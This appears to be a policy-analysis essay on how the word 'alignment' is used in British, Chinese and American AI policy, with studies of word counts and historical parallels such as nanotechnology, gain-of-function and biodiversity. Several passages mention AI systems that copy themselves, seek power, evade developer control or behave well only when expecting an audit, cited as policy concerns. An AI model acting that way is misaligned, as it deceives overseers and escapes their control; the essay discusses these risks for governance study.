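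Strictly speaking, only the question about design concerns alignment. The other concerns control, because it assumes that alignment may already have failed. The AI Security Institute uses "alignment" to cover both. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the goal of alignment research as AI that does what people intend, has no harmful side effects and "remains under human oversight and control". MIRI had used the term just as broadly. This broadening brings the term's meaning closer to the danger.

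The Alignment Project is the clearest case in Britain of a fund described in loose terms but spent on a precise purpose. Ministers could present it as a source of trust, growth and better public services while staff at the AI Security Institute chose projects on misaligned systems. The loose language may have helped to secure the money, though no document shows that it did. It is unclear how long the effort will last. The institute at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme that year was unlikely.

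### Values and control in Chinese policy

China attended the Bletchley summit, so its government has endorsed the declaration's phrase about human intent. Das relayed a Financial Times report that some Chinese academics there wanted stricter measures against an "existential risk to humanity" than the declaration contained, though they did not speak for the state.

Chinese policy at the time addressed values and control in separate documents. The generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 demand alignment in the values sense by requiring services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidding content that incites people to overthrow the state. Two weeks before the summit, China announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is addressed to other countries and calls for AI to always remain under human control.

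Both subjects appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. The framework is non-binding guidance. Its ethical risks include the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. That passage meets a strict test for loss of control and is more explicit than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

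In a different part, the 2024 framework says developers should check their models for bias, inspect their training data and design reliable alignment algorithms, so that risks to do with values and ethics stay controllable. The focus on bias and data quality suggests the values sense of alignment. But the framework also classes a takeover by AI as an ethical risk, so an algorithm that kept ethical risks controllable would have to deal with takeover as well. The drafters may have intended this connection, or it may be an accident of how they sorted the risks.

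The revised framework of September 2025 gives control more prominence by including the prevention of loss of control in a governing principle, alongside trustworthy use. The principle's title mentions neither values nor alignment, so the title alone does not show whether the drafters now see alignment as a means of keeping control. The two versions together address both official values and human control, but only the values reading of alignment has clear support. A Chinese developer would also know from the 2023 rules which values the state means, which would explain the testing at DeepSeek that Clark described to Congress.

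These frameworks are easy to confuse with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which has a similar name but is not a statement of government policy. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI produced it, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists it among its references.

A search of English translations of Chinese documents can find "alignment" where the Chinese refers only to ordinary compliance. The Chinese technical term for alignment is *duiqi*, an everyday verb for lining things up, such as text on a page. Officials who mean that a policy agrees with a law or a value normally write *fuhe*, "to conform to", which translators sometimes render as "align with". *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese ministry does not have to choose between the two, whereas the British institute did.

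The Chinese terms for control are the easiest to misread. *Kekong*, "controllable", has long appeared in Chinese technology policy in the phrase "secure and controllable", which largely concerned dependence on foreign suppliers. A call for controllable AI may therefore mean AI that people can stop, or AI that no foreign company can cut off from China. *Shikong*, "loss of control", is also broad. The 2025 framework applies it to knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, where the danger is that information reaches the wrong people, whether or not the AI resists anyone.

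## Word counts, citation studies and surveys

Most of the few dozen documents discussed so far stand out because they concern alignment or loss of control. A count over thousands of texts would avoid that bias. It could show how common each meaning of "alignment" is and whether the mix has changed since 2021. But a computer search matches spelling, which is the same for all four senses.

### Why a raw count misleads

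Suppose a researcher searches everything a government department published in 2022 and in 2025 for words beginning with "align", then reads each hit and sorts it by meaning. The results in this made-up case are as follows.

| Sense | Hits in 2022 | Hits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | 34 | 80 |
| Performance | 2 | 4 |
| Values | 2 | 12 |
| Intent | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 100 |

The raw count rises from 40 to 100, but 46 of the 60 extra hits are administrative phrases like "aligned with the framework". Without the administrative uses, the number of hits about AI systems rises from 6 to 20, and most of that growth is in the values sense. Uses in the intent sense double, but their share of the hits about AI systems falls from a third to a fifth. Someone could cite the doubling as evidence that the broad meaning helped, or the falling share as evidence that it diverted attention. If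 the department published two and a half times as many pages in 2025, the word did not become more frequent per page.

The same problem occurs in real texts. Two of the three uses of "alignment" in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI were administrative. The academic study *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) adds to the confusion by using the word for the coherence of national strategies.

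The result of a word count also depends on its rules. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, the McKinsey Global Institute searched the Congressional Record for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". It counted one mention per event, however often speakers repeated the phrase, and ignored abbreviations and variant forms. A count of "alignment" under those rules would miss "aligned" and would count an hour's debate the same as the reading of a bill.

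### Sorting speeches by subject

Nobody seems to have published a count of "alignment" in policy texts that separates the term's different meanings. The closest precedent is a study of another subject, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 for those about AI and work. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 candidates. A language model then screened each one, without being given the speaker's party, and kept 5,317, rejecting nearly three in four as off the subject.

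Sorting the keyword hits also made the trend steeper. The hits rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, an increase of about 60%. Over the same period, the share of those hits that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so speeches about AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches.

The model's relevance labels matched a human coder's on 97.8% of 538 speeches. They matched a second coder's on 85.8% of another 190, which Chueri and Törnberg had weighted towards difficult cases. Sorting uses of "alignment" by sense would probably be more like the difficult set, because even a careful human reader can be unsure which sense a phrase such as "aligned with human intent" has.

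The material for such a study exists. *Politics of Feelings* (2026), a study of emotion in American politics, uses 1,766,113 Congressional Record speeches from 1973 to 2024. *CoCoHD* (2024) is a dataset of congressional committee hearings, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) contains full texts of laws and agency documents.

Researchers would search these texts for every form of "align" and "misalign", and separately for passages about deception, shutdown and escape, since laws like SB 53 describe the danger in those terms. Two people would then sort a sample of the hits by sense, without seeing the date or the speaker's name, and would keep a category for ambiguous cases. A model could sort the rest, but its overall accuracy would be a poor measure of its performance. In the made-up department, a model that labelled every hit "administrative" would be right 80%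 of the time in 2025 but would find no alignment research. The researchers would therefore have to test the model on a sample with plenty of intent-sense uses. They could report each trend with and without the ambiguous cases.

Word counts of hearing transcripts should separate legislators from witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified over 15 hours. Leach found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Frequent use of "alignment" in a transcript may therefore reflect only the chairman's choice of witnesses.

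### Counting risks in the AGORA archive

One existing count classifies documents by subject rather than vocabulary. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the 684 American federal documents in the AGORA archive whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities maintain AGORA, which collects AI laws, regulations and standards. A language model had scored each document on 24 kinds of risk, according to whether it omitted the risk, mentioned it briefly or set out specific measures against it. Six of the 24 are relevant here.

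| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

About one document in eighteen mentions an AI that pursues its own goals, and nearly seven times as many mention systems that work badly. But federal documents that mention an AI's own goals are about as likely to go into detail as those that mention unreliable systems (26% against 27%).

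Not all of the 38 documents are about alignment in the intent sense. The definition of that risk covers conflict with "ethical standards or human goals or values", especially the goals of designers and users, so a benefits assistant that refuses valid claims from one ethnic group might qualify. But 38 may be too low as a count of documents that raise concern about losing control. Biden's order defined the models of concern by what they could do, including evading oversight, and a coder might file that under dangerous capabilities, along with helping people build weapons.

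The labels are rough as well. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced them, warns that its model tends to label a text as covering a risk when the text merely uses governance language. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a trial, run before the full analysis, that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six federal documents picked at random would probably include none about an AI's own goals, so a trial of that size provides little evidence of how well the model recognises such documents.

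The number of documents also depends on how the archive divides them. According to Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, the archive splits a large law such as the annual defence act into separate documents for its AI provisions. Hung and colleagues then give every document equal weight, so a clause in a failed bill counts as much as an executive order.

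AGORA's own tags have a different limitation. The human annotators who apply them consider only operative text, and screeners leave out documents that mention AI only in a preamble or a list of findings. This suits people who want to know what the law requires, but Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which speaks of alignment with human intent, is not operative text. Agreement between annotators also varied by tag when Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of people tag the same 21 documents. The agreement score was 0.83 overall but as low as 0.43 for one tag, where 1 is perfect. Recent documents may have no tags yet. In *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), AGORA's record of Trump's June 2026 order, the tags were still in progress and an editor had yet to review the machine-written summary.

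None of this shows which of the 38 documents use the word "alignment", or whether the number per year rose or fell as the word spread. Reading them would take a few days and be more informative on this point than another automatic count.

### Two research communities

The division between the values and intent senses roughly parallels one among researchers. AI ethics researchers mostly study bias, accountability and present harms, and AI safety researchers study deception, loss of control and catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two groups are by mapping who writes papers with whom. They chose not to use citations, which are a noisy signal because, for example, one paper may cite another only to attack it.

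The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and whose main topic a language model classified as safety or ethics. Each paper's score was the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list, and each author's score combined the scores of their papers. The co-authorship map covered the 4,564 authors with more than one paper in the collection and linked those who had written together. In 83.1% of the links, both authors were on the same side, safety or ethics.

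Part of the 83.1% figure, which suggests a divide between the fields, comes from the method itself. Authors are assigned to a side by the keywords of their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they will tend to be assigned to the same side whatever the field is like. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random among the authors and found that chance would almost never produce so high a figure. But shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so the test does not measure how much of the 83.1% that similarity explains.

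The line between the two camps is also unclear. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had keywords from both lists. Links between the camps must involve some of these people, since an author with only ethics papers cannot share a paper with one who has only safety papers. The headline figure therefore presumably assigns each mixed author to one camp. "Explainability" is on the safety list, while "transparency" and "meaningful human control" are on the ethics list.

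Another of their measures suggests a milder separation. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected this way, so ethics researchers can, on average, reach a larger share of safety researchers than of other ethics researchers.

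There are probably two overlapping circles of collaborators, and officials who consult only one will hear only one account of alignment. The circles' aims may still be compatible, just as cardiologists and oncologists seldom write papers together but both want their patients to live. Roytburg and Miller themselves regard the aims as complementary. A technique that serves one aim at the other's expense would be better evidence of a conflict, and Jha and colleagues propose one. Training models to stop making things up reduces misinformation, but it also makes them more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not want without extra safeguards.

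Finding out which researchers influenced policy requires citations. *MAIR* (2021) describes software that identifies the research papers that AI policy documents refer to, with explainable AI as its test case. The same approach could show whether a strategy that mentions alignment draws on MIRI's papers or on the ethics literature. It would miss influence through conversations and through testimony, where American legislators first encountered the word.

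### What people take the words to mean

Counts of words and authors don't show what a reader understands by a term. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) studied this for the term "AI" in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, separating definitions that compare machines with humans from those that describe a function, such as achieving a specified goal. In a survey of 98 AI researchers, 18 wrote their own definition, and 72% of these were functional. In another survey, of 86 researchers, 65% chose a functional definition as the best of four examples. Of the 40 policy documents the team read, 15 did not define AI, and 57% of the definitions in the rest compared it with humans.

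Eighteen definitions is a small number, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56%. The policy documents came from companies and campaigning organisations as well as governments, so they are an imperfect guide to what officials think. As a check, Krafft and colleagues searched for the word "human" and found it in 62% of the policy definitions but only 28% of the researchers'. Like a search for "align", this can misclassify definitions. The definition they recommend to policymakers, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, refers to "human-defined objectives", so it would be grouped with the definitions they want to replace.

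Some researchers like the OECD's wording partly because it makes clear that the goals belong to people and are not intrinsic to the machine. But the same phrase in American federal law does not cover goals that nobody intended. A definition can therefore match how researchers use "AI" and still make misalignment harder to express.

Krafft and colleagues also worried about a diversion, but in the opposite direction. They thought humanlike definitions might draw policymakers towards hypothetical future machines and away from harms already occurring. They found a difference in definitions but did not measure how much of each document dealt with future or present harms, so the diversion remained a conjecture.

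Surveys of this sort can measure understanding or alarm, and the two are easy to confuse. Krafft and colleagues cite a British survey in which 85% of people had heard of AI. Of the 622 who described it, 155 said it meant robots. Those 155 may have been frightened of AI, but a poll about their fears would have recorded fears of robots. In the 2019 survey, 83% of researchers also said they considered discrimination relevant to AI, and 42% said the same of existential threats. These figures, which predate ChatGPT, are closer to a measure of concern, but they don't show what the respondents thought an existential threat from AI would involve.

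A test of how officials understand "alignment" would need to measure both comprehension and worry. Experimenters could give officials the same short news item, randomly varying whether it used "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "keeping AI under human control". They would then ask which of several faults in a benefits office the item described, and how worried the reader was. An official who takes alignment to mean freedom from bias might be very worried but fail to identify the correct fault, an AI assistant that behaves well only when it expects an audit. Another might identify it immediately but worry little because they consider it unlikely. If experimenters asked only about worry, the first official would seem to have understood the item better.

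### From counts to causes

If someone did the missing count and found that uses of "alignment" in the values sense rose after 2021 while passages on loss of control became rarer, there would be several possible explanations. The broad meaning might have displaced discussion of loss of control. A change of government, like the one in Washington in January 2025, could also produce both trends. Or officials might have lost interest in loss of control first, then kept the word and used it for something else.

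*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the reverse accusation, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It separates the question of whether hype and investment in AI have grown from the question of whether talk of existential risk caused the growth. The charge against "alignment" also requires separate evidence of a change and of its cause, and counts can help only with the first.

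*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion pieces and other argumentative texts on AI in Sweden, found more emphasis on short-term risks after the release of ChatGPT and little discussion of long-term risks. Use of the word "alignment" may well have risen over the same years. The release of a chatbot that everybody could try would explain both trends, so their coincidence would not show that the word had displaced concern about long-term danger.

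Word counts, co-author maps and surveys cannot establish that a change in the meaning of "alignment" caused a change in policy attention, because nobody can observe what the same governments would have done in the same years if the word had kept its narrow meaning. Closer comparisons would narrow the possible explanations. The best case would be an agency that changed its use of the word while its leaders, budget and legal duties stayed the same, but such agencies are rare. Wording experiments establish cause, but only for what readers think shortly after reading a page.

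## Earlier technical terms that entered politics: nanotechnology, gain-of-function, biodiversity and AI safety

Politicians borrowed terms from specialists long before "alignment", and some of those terms are old enough to show what happened to the concerns behind them. The man who made "nanotechnology" famous thinks the term lost its original subject. "Gain-of-function" was an ordinary laboratory phrase before it became the label for a national dispute. Conservationists mostly consider "biodiversity" a success. "AI safety" is more recent, but many people who use it also use "alignment".

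### Nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a technology that nobody had built. Its central device was the assembler. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) describes this as a device that can position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions in almost any environment. A machine that could build almost anything could also copy itself. Drexler expected the technology to create enormous wealth, but he also warned that self-copying machines might escape and multiply at the expense of everything alive, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

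The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, before Drexler's book made it popular. Few scientists wanted the label at first. Even in the 1990s, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Nanotech’s Troubled Past* (2013), most people in the field would have described their work as atomic or molecular engineering.

That changed with federal funding. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and federal spending under that heading rose from about $464 million in 2001 to about $1.2 billion in 2005. The initiative applied the word to work on materials between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Semiconductor Digest noted that Drexler thought this definition too broad. It would include a hypothetical assembler, but it also includes a stain-resistant coating for trousers.

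Drexler told Salon (2003) that political leaders had his concept of molecular manufacturing in mind when they launched the initiative, and that scientists doing other good work then relabelled their work to get the funding. An article in The New Atlantis (2004) also said that lawmakers believed they were investing in molecular manufacturing. Clinton's speech only partly supports this. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on arranging atoms one by one, but the benefits he promised were strong, light materials, very dense data storage and early detection of tumours, none of which needs an assembler. A reader replying to another article in The New Atlantis called the whole story of a programme founded on Drexler's vision and then hijacked by chemists a "futurists' fable".

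The hazard became awkward for the programme almost immediately. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an alarmed essay in *Wired* about self-replicating technologies. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading advocate of the national initiative, answered in *Scientific American* the following year that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, maintains that Smalley was trying to protect government funding, which may be true but would not make his argument wrong.

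Smalley argued that a machine could not control every atom in a chemical reaction. A reaction involves several atoms in a very small space, and the machine would need several fingers there to control them. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not fit, and the atoms they handled would stick to them. In the exchange that Baum introduced in December 2003, Drexler, who had designs and calculations but no working machine, replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, as the ribosome in a living cell does when it builds a protein. Smalley then asked which chemistry they would use. Ribosomes work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon chips, and he saw no equally versatile chemistry outside it.

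The New Atlantis wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, which oddly puts the burden of proof on his critics. A person who wants public money for a machine ought to give some evidence that it will work. But a possible danger can deserve a modest study while its feasibility is still in doubt. Smalley's argument was a decent reason not to fund assemblers, but a weaker one to stop thinking about what they might do.

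Congress settled between the two positions, mostly leaving Drexler's technology out of the law but keeping the hazard he had described. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed two days after the date of the published exchange, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier House version had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final act instead called for a study of molecular self-assembly, which covers much ordinary chemistry, such as soap molecules arranging themselves into a film. The blog post *clash of nanotech titans* (2003) complained that the government had already decided that molecular manufacturing was impossible and unworthy of study. But the act also ordered a second study, on responsible development, whose listed topics included self-replicating machines and their release into nature.

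The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined Drexler's proposals despite the change of wording and reported in 2006. It found that researchers could calculate how such systems might perform, but could not reliably predict the speeds, error rates or range of reactions the systems would achieve. It recommended funding experiments that could link the theory to demonstrable results. The council endorsed neither Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible nor Drexler's confidence in them. No large federal programme on assemblers followed.

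Funding grew, but very little of it went to the original subject. It is much less clear whether the broad definition caused this. Drexler had no working device, most chemists were unconvinced, and it is hard to imagine Congress spending a billion dollars a year on assemblers under any name. Drexler himself weakened the case for alarm in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines.

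The best evidence of harm from the shared name is Drexler's claim, also in Salon, that scientists who sympathised with his ideas censored themselves to avoid looking like dreamers while practical projects got the money. If that is right, the wider field had a reason to distance itself from the person who popularised its name. Something similar could happen to alignment, since a company that sells "aligned" chatbots may not want customers to think about machines that escape. But American and European officials have written rules on loss of control without waiting for anyone to prove it likely. And while nobody had an assembler to test in 2003, language models already exist, and engineers can test whether one deceives an auditor.

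### Gain-of-function

In genetics, a gain-of-function mutation gives an organism a new or stronger property. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* (Warmbrod, Montague and Gronvall, 2021) gives the example of a mutation that doubles how fast a microbe digests some substance. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) found 20,099 biomedical papers with the phrase in the title or abstract. Over 73% were about genes, mostly human ones, in fields such as cancer and neurobiology, and mentioned no microbe. Only 145 appeared to concern dangerous research, and 59 of those were reviews or commentaries.

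The phrase "gain-of-function" became political through research on bird flu. In late 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity considered two unpublished papers on H5N1 viruses altered to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily between people. The board first asked the journals to leave out certain details, then reversed itself in March 2012, unanimously on one paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the other. Meanwhile, influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work.

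Epstein (2025) traces the rules that followed in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2013 the US health department required high-level review of H5N1 projects likely to confer "gain-of-function attributes" that would let the virus spread among mammals. The department acknowledged in a footnote that the phrase usually has a much broader meaning. Epstein thinks this ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for the next decade.

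In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. A run of accidents in government laboratories with anthrax, forgotten smallpox vials and a contaminated flu sample prompted the decision. The accidents had little to do with gain-of-function research, and none involved enhancing a virus, but officials used the term to define the category of research they would restrict.

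Officials then spent years trying to define the research that worried them. Warmbrod and colleagues explain that the obvious definitions of gain-of-function cover either too much or too little. A definition that includes every experiment in which a germ might evolve also covers diagnostic laboratories that merely grow samples. One limited to deliberate genetic engineering leaves out one of the two ferret experiments, because it used random mutations. In 2017, officials largely dropped the phrase and defined the pathogen instead. Reviewers had to ask whether a germ was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, whether it was likely to cause serious illness or death, and whether the project would enhance either quality. The table compares this policy with those before and after it.

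| Policy | Agents covered | What triggered review or a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | The virus might become more harmful, or spread more easily among mammals through the airways |
| 2017 review policy | Highly virulent pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people | Enhanced transmissibility or virulence; natural strains exempt |
| 2024 review policy | Pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease | Enhancement, including evasion of immunity, or making such a pathogen out of a milder one |
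| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, including those that harm only plants or animals | Any of seven outcomes, if "significant negative societal consequences" could result |

The 2017 wording was an improvement for reviewers, and Warmbrod and colleagues thought "potential pandemic pathogen" described the true concern better than the older phrase did. The new wording still left a lot to judgment, and outside experts kept asking the government to be more open about how it applied the test. A policy with a precise trigger for review could also protect less. Earlier policies barred building a pathogen that would be very unlikely ever to arise outside the laboratory, because research on it would create danger and prevent almost none. Epstein points out that the 2024 policy dropped this rule.

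The older phrase "gain-of-function" remained in use outside government. When the COVID-19 pandemic led people to ask what American agencies had funded in Wuhan, politicians used the phrase in a general sense and health officials answered in the regulatory one. In May 2024 a House subcommittee asked Lawrence Tabak, deputy head of the National Institutes of Health, whether the agency had funded gain-of-function research there. He answered that it depended on the definition, and that in the generic sense it had. Because the two sides used different definitions, each could accuse the other of dishonesty even if they agreed about which experiments had been done. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* records that the House had voted in November 2023 to bar federal money for "gain of function" research.

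The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days and end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, appeared more than a year later, on 20 July 2026. It bans funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes, provided the societal condition also holds. Research that only might do so goes to a new review body. Scientists who fail to report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

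Neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 policy would have covered a study of how a wheat fungus becomes resistant to a common fungicide. Resistance to a useful agricultural treatment is one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy, so that policy would cover the study if the resistant fungus could do substantial damage to farming or the economy. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it could. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the definitions are broad. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

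The phrase "gain of function" is back in federal policy, now preceded by "dangerous", less than a decade after officials largely dropped it. Godbold and colleagues consider it a poor name for risky work, partly because the people who do such work seldom use it. They collected 62 papers in which researchers gave one microbe a disease-related function from another, and only 12 had the phrase in the title or abstract.

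Still, policymakers did not neglect the original concern. In 2011 the United States had no general policy on enhancing pathogens that might cause a pandemic. By 2026 it had a funding ban, though most privately funded work fell outside it. The broad phrase "gain-of-function" kept the subject in the news but made the rules harder to apply. California's SB 53 avoided some of this trouble with AI by naming specific events, such as a model evading its developer's control, rather than requiring "alignment". The experience of 2017 shows that specific wording helps the people who apply a rule even when everyone else keeps using the vaguer term.

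### Biodiversity

Walter Rosen, an official at the US National Research Council, introduced "biodiversity" while planning the National Forum on BioDiversity, held in Washington in September 1986. He later told the scholar David Takacs that he had taken the "logical" out of "biological", and that he wanted to make room for emotion. The people who promoted the term wanted it to spread, so they did not lose control of it when it entered politics.

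The forum had more than 60 speakers, including economists, philosophers and officials of lending agencies, according to *Biodiversity*, the book of its papers (Wilson and Peter, 1988). Hundreds of people attended, newspapers covered it widely, and an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 more people watched a panel by satellite at over 100 sites. In the book's foreword, the biologist E. O. Wilson praised the word "biodiversity" for representing such a range of subjects "as well as any term can". The underlying concern was extinction. Scientists had argued since the 1970s that people should preserve the variety of life because nobody knows which species will turn out to matter, and in 1980 the International Union for Conservation of Nature called such preservation "insurance and investment".

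Six years after the forum, governments agreed on the Convention on Biological Diversity. It defines biological diversity as the variability among living organisms from all sources, including diversity within species, between species and of ecosystems. *Nature and Human Society* (1997) says 175 governments had ratified it, and that it had a surprising number of scientific provisions for what was essentially a political treaty. The broad definition gave different governments something to value, whether crops and medicines, forests or wildlife for its own sake.

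Biodiversity is the strongest of the four cases for the view that a broad term can help. Its broad meaning still includes the original worry about extinction, because a species that dies out reduces biodiversity under nearly any definition. The remedies overlap too. A government that protects a forest for its timber, water or beauty also protects beetles that no biologist has named. The remedies overlap much less when alignment is used in the values sense. Testing a benefits office's AI assistant for ethnic bias is worthwhile, but the test will not reveal whether the assistant behaves differently when it expects an audit.

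The word "biodiversity" may deserve less credit than it gets. Wilson wrote that interest in the subject was evident by 1980 and grew steadily until the forum. He attributed this to better data on deforestation and extinction, and to a growing awareness that conservation and economic development depend on each other. The convention shows that governments could agree on a broad idea, but it uses the older phrase "biological diversity", so it is not quite evidence that Rosen's shorter word led them to it.

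Philosophers and ecologists have complained for decades that "biodiversity" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity* reports that academics do not agree on the concept's definition, value or even history. Different measures can conflict, because one area may have a few species that differ greatly in what they do, while another has many similar species. The goal of protecting biodiversity therefore does not settle which area a planner should choose if she has money for only one reserve. *The vagueness of "biodiversity" and its implications in practice* argues that agreement on the word can hide profound disagreement about what the problem is, and so hinder coordination.

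Some critics want to drop the concept of biodiversity altogether. They point out that people do not value diversity for its own sake and would not, for example, welcome a greater variety of parasites. Elliott (2020), in *Framing conservation*, reports a different worry, that scientists can slip their own values into policy if everyone agrees that biodiversity deserves protection and scientists decide how to measure it. Elliott would keep the word and add others, such as "food security" for people who care about nature mainly for what it provides.

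The more damaging complaint is that governments are falling short of their biodiversity targets. In October 2026 the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) acknowledged that the world was off track to meet the 23 targets governments had set for 2030. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* adds that governments had missed almost all of the previous set, which expired in 2020. Biodiversity finance totalled $186 billion between 2020 and 2023, against a target of $200 billion a year by 2030. National plans would protect about 23% of land and sea by 2030, short of the 30% goal.

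Conservation competes with farming, mining and fishing whatever anyone calls it, so the word "biodiversity" explains at most part of the shortfall. Dialogue Earth found that governments paid most attention to targets that are traditional and easy to count, such as protected areas, and least to subsidies and finance. A broad meaning of alignment may therefore not bring governments to the hard part, as some people hope it eventually will. Ministries may start with measurable things, such as accuracy and bias tests, and go no further.

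### AI safety

In the early 2010s, most people who spoke of "AI safety" belonged to a small group worried about superintelligence. The phrase reached mainstream machine learning through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, then mostly at Google and OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or avoid seeing a mess so that it would be rewarded for a clean room. They thought researchers could study such problems without invoking extreme scenarios.

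The robot that hides the mess and the benefits assistant that wears applicants down have the same fault, so this first broadening of the term kept the original mechanism but lowered the stakes. It probably also made the subject more respectable, and some people in the field think that was deliberate. With language models, AI safety also came to cover toxic text, racial and gender bias, and false information. By January 2025 it extended to environmental effects, which the first International AI Safety Report included.

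Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress gave the American one about $10 million for 2024.

By early 2025 "safety" had become a political liability. At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change, but the announcement said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse.

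The U.S. AI Safety Institute's new name took longer to settle. At the end of May the plan was to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Within a week, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a name without "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page calls the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial systems while still evaluating their safety and vulnerabilities.

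Much of the testing continued. According to SSTI, a group that follows technology policy, the centre was to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and make voluntary agreements with developers. NIST, its parent agency, later described working with OpenAI, Anthropic and the renamed British institute to find security weaknesses in the two companies' models. A taskforce set up under Biden that tests models for national security risks was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the change continued the institute's core mission under a new name.

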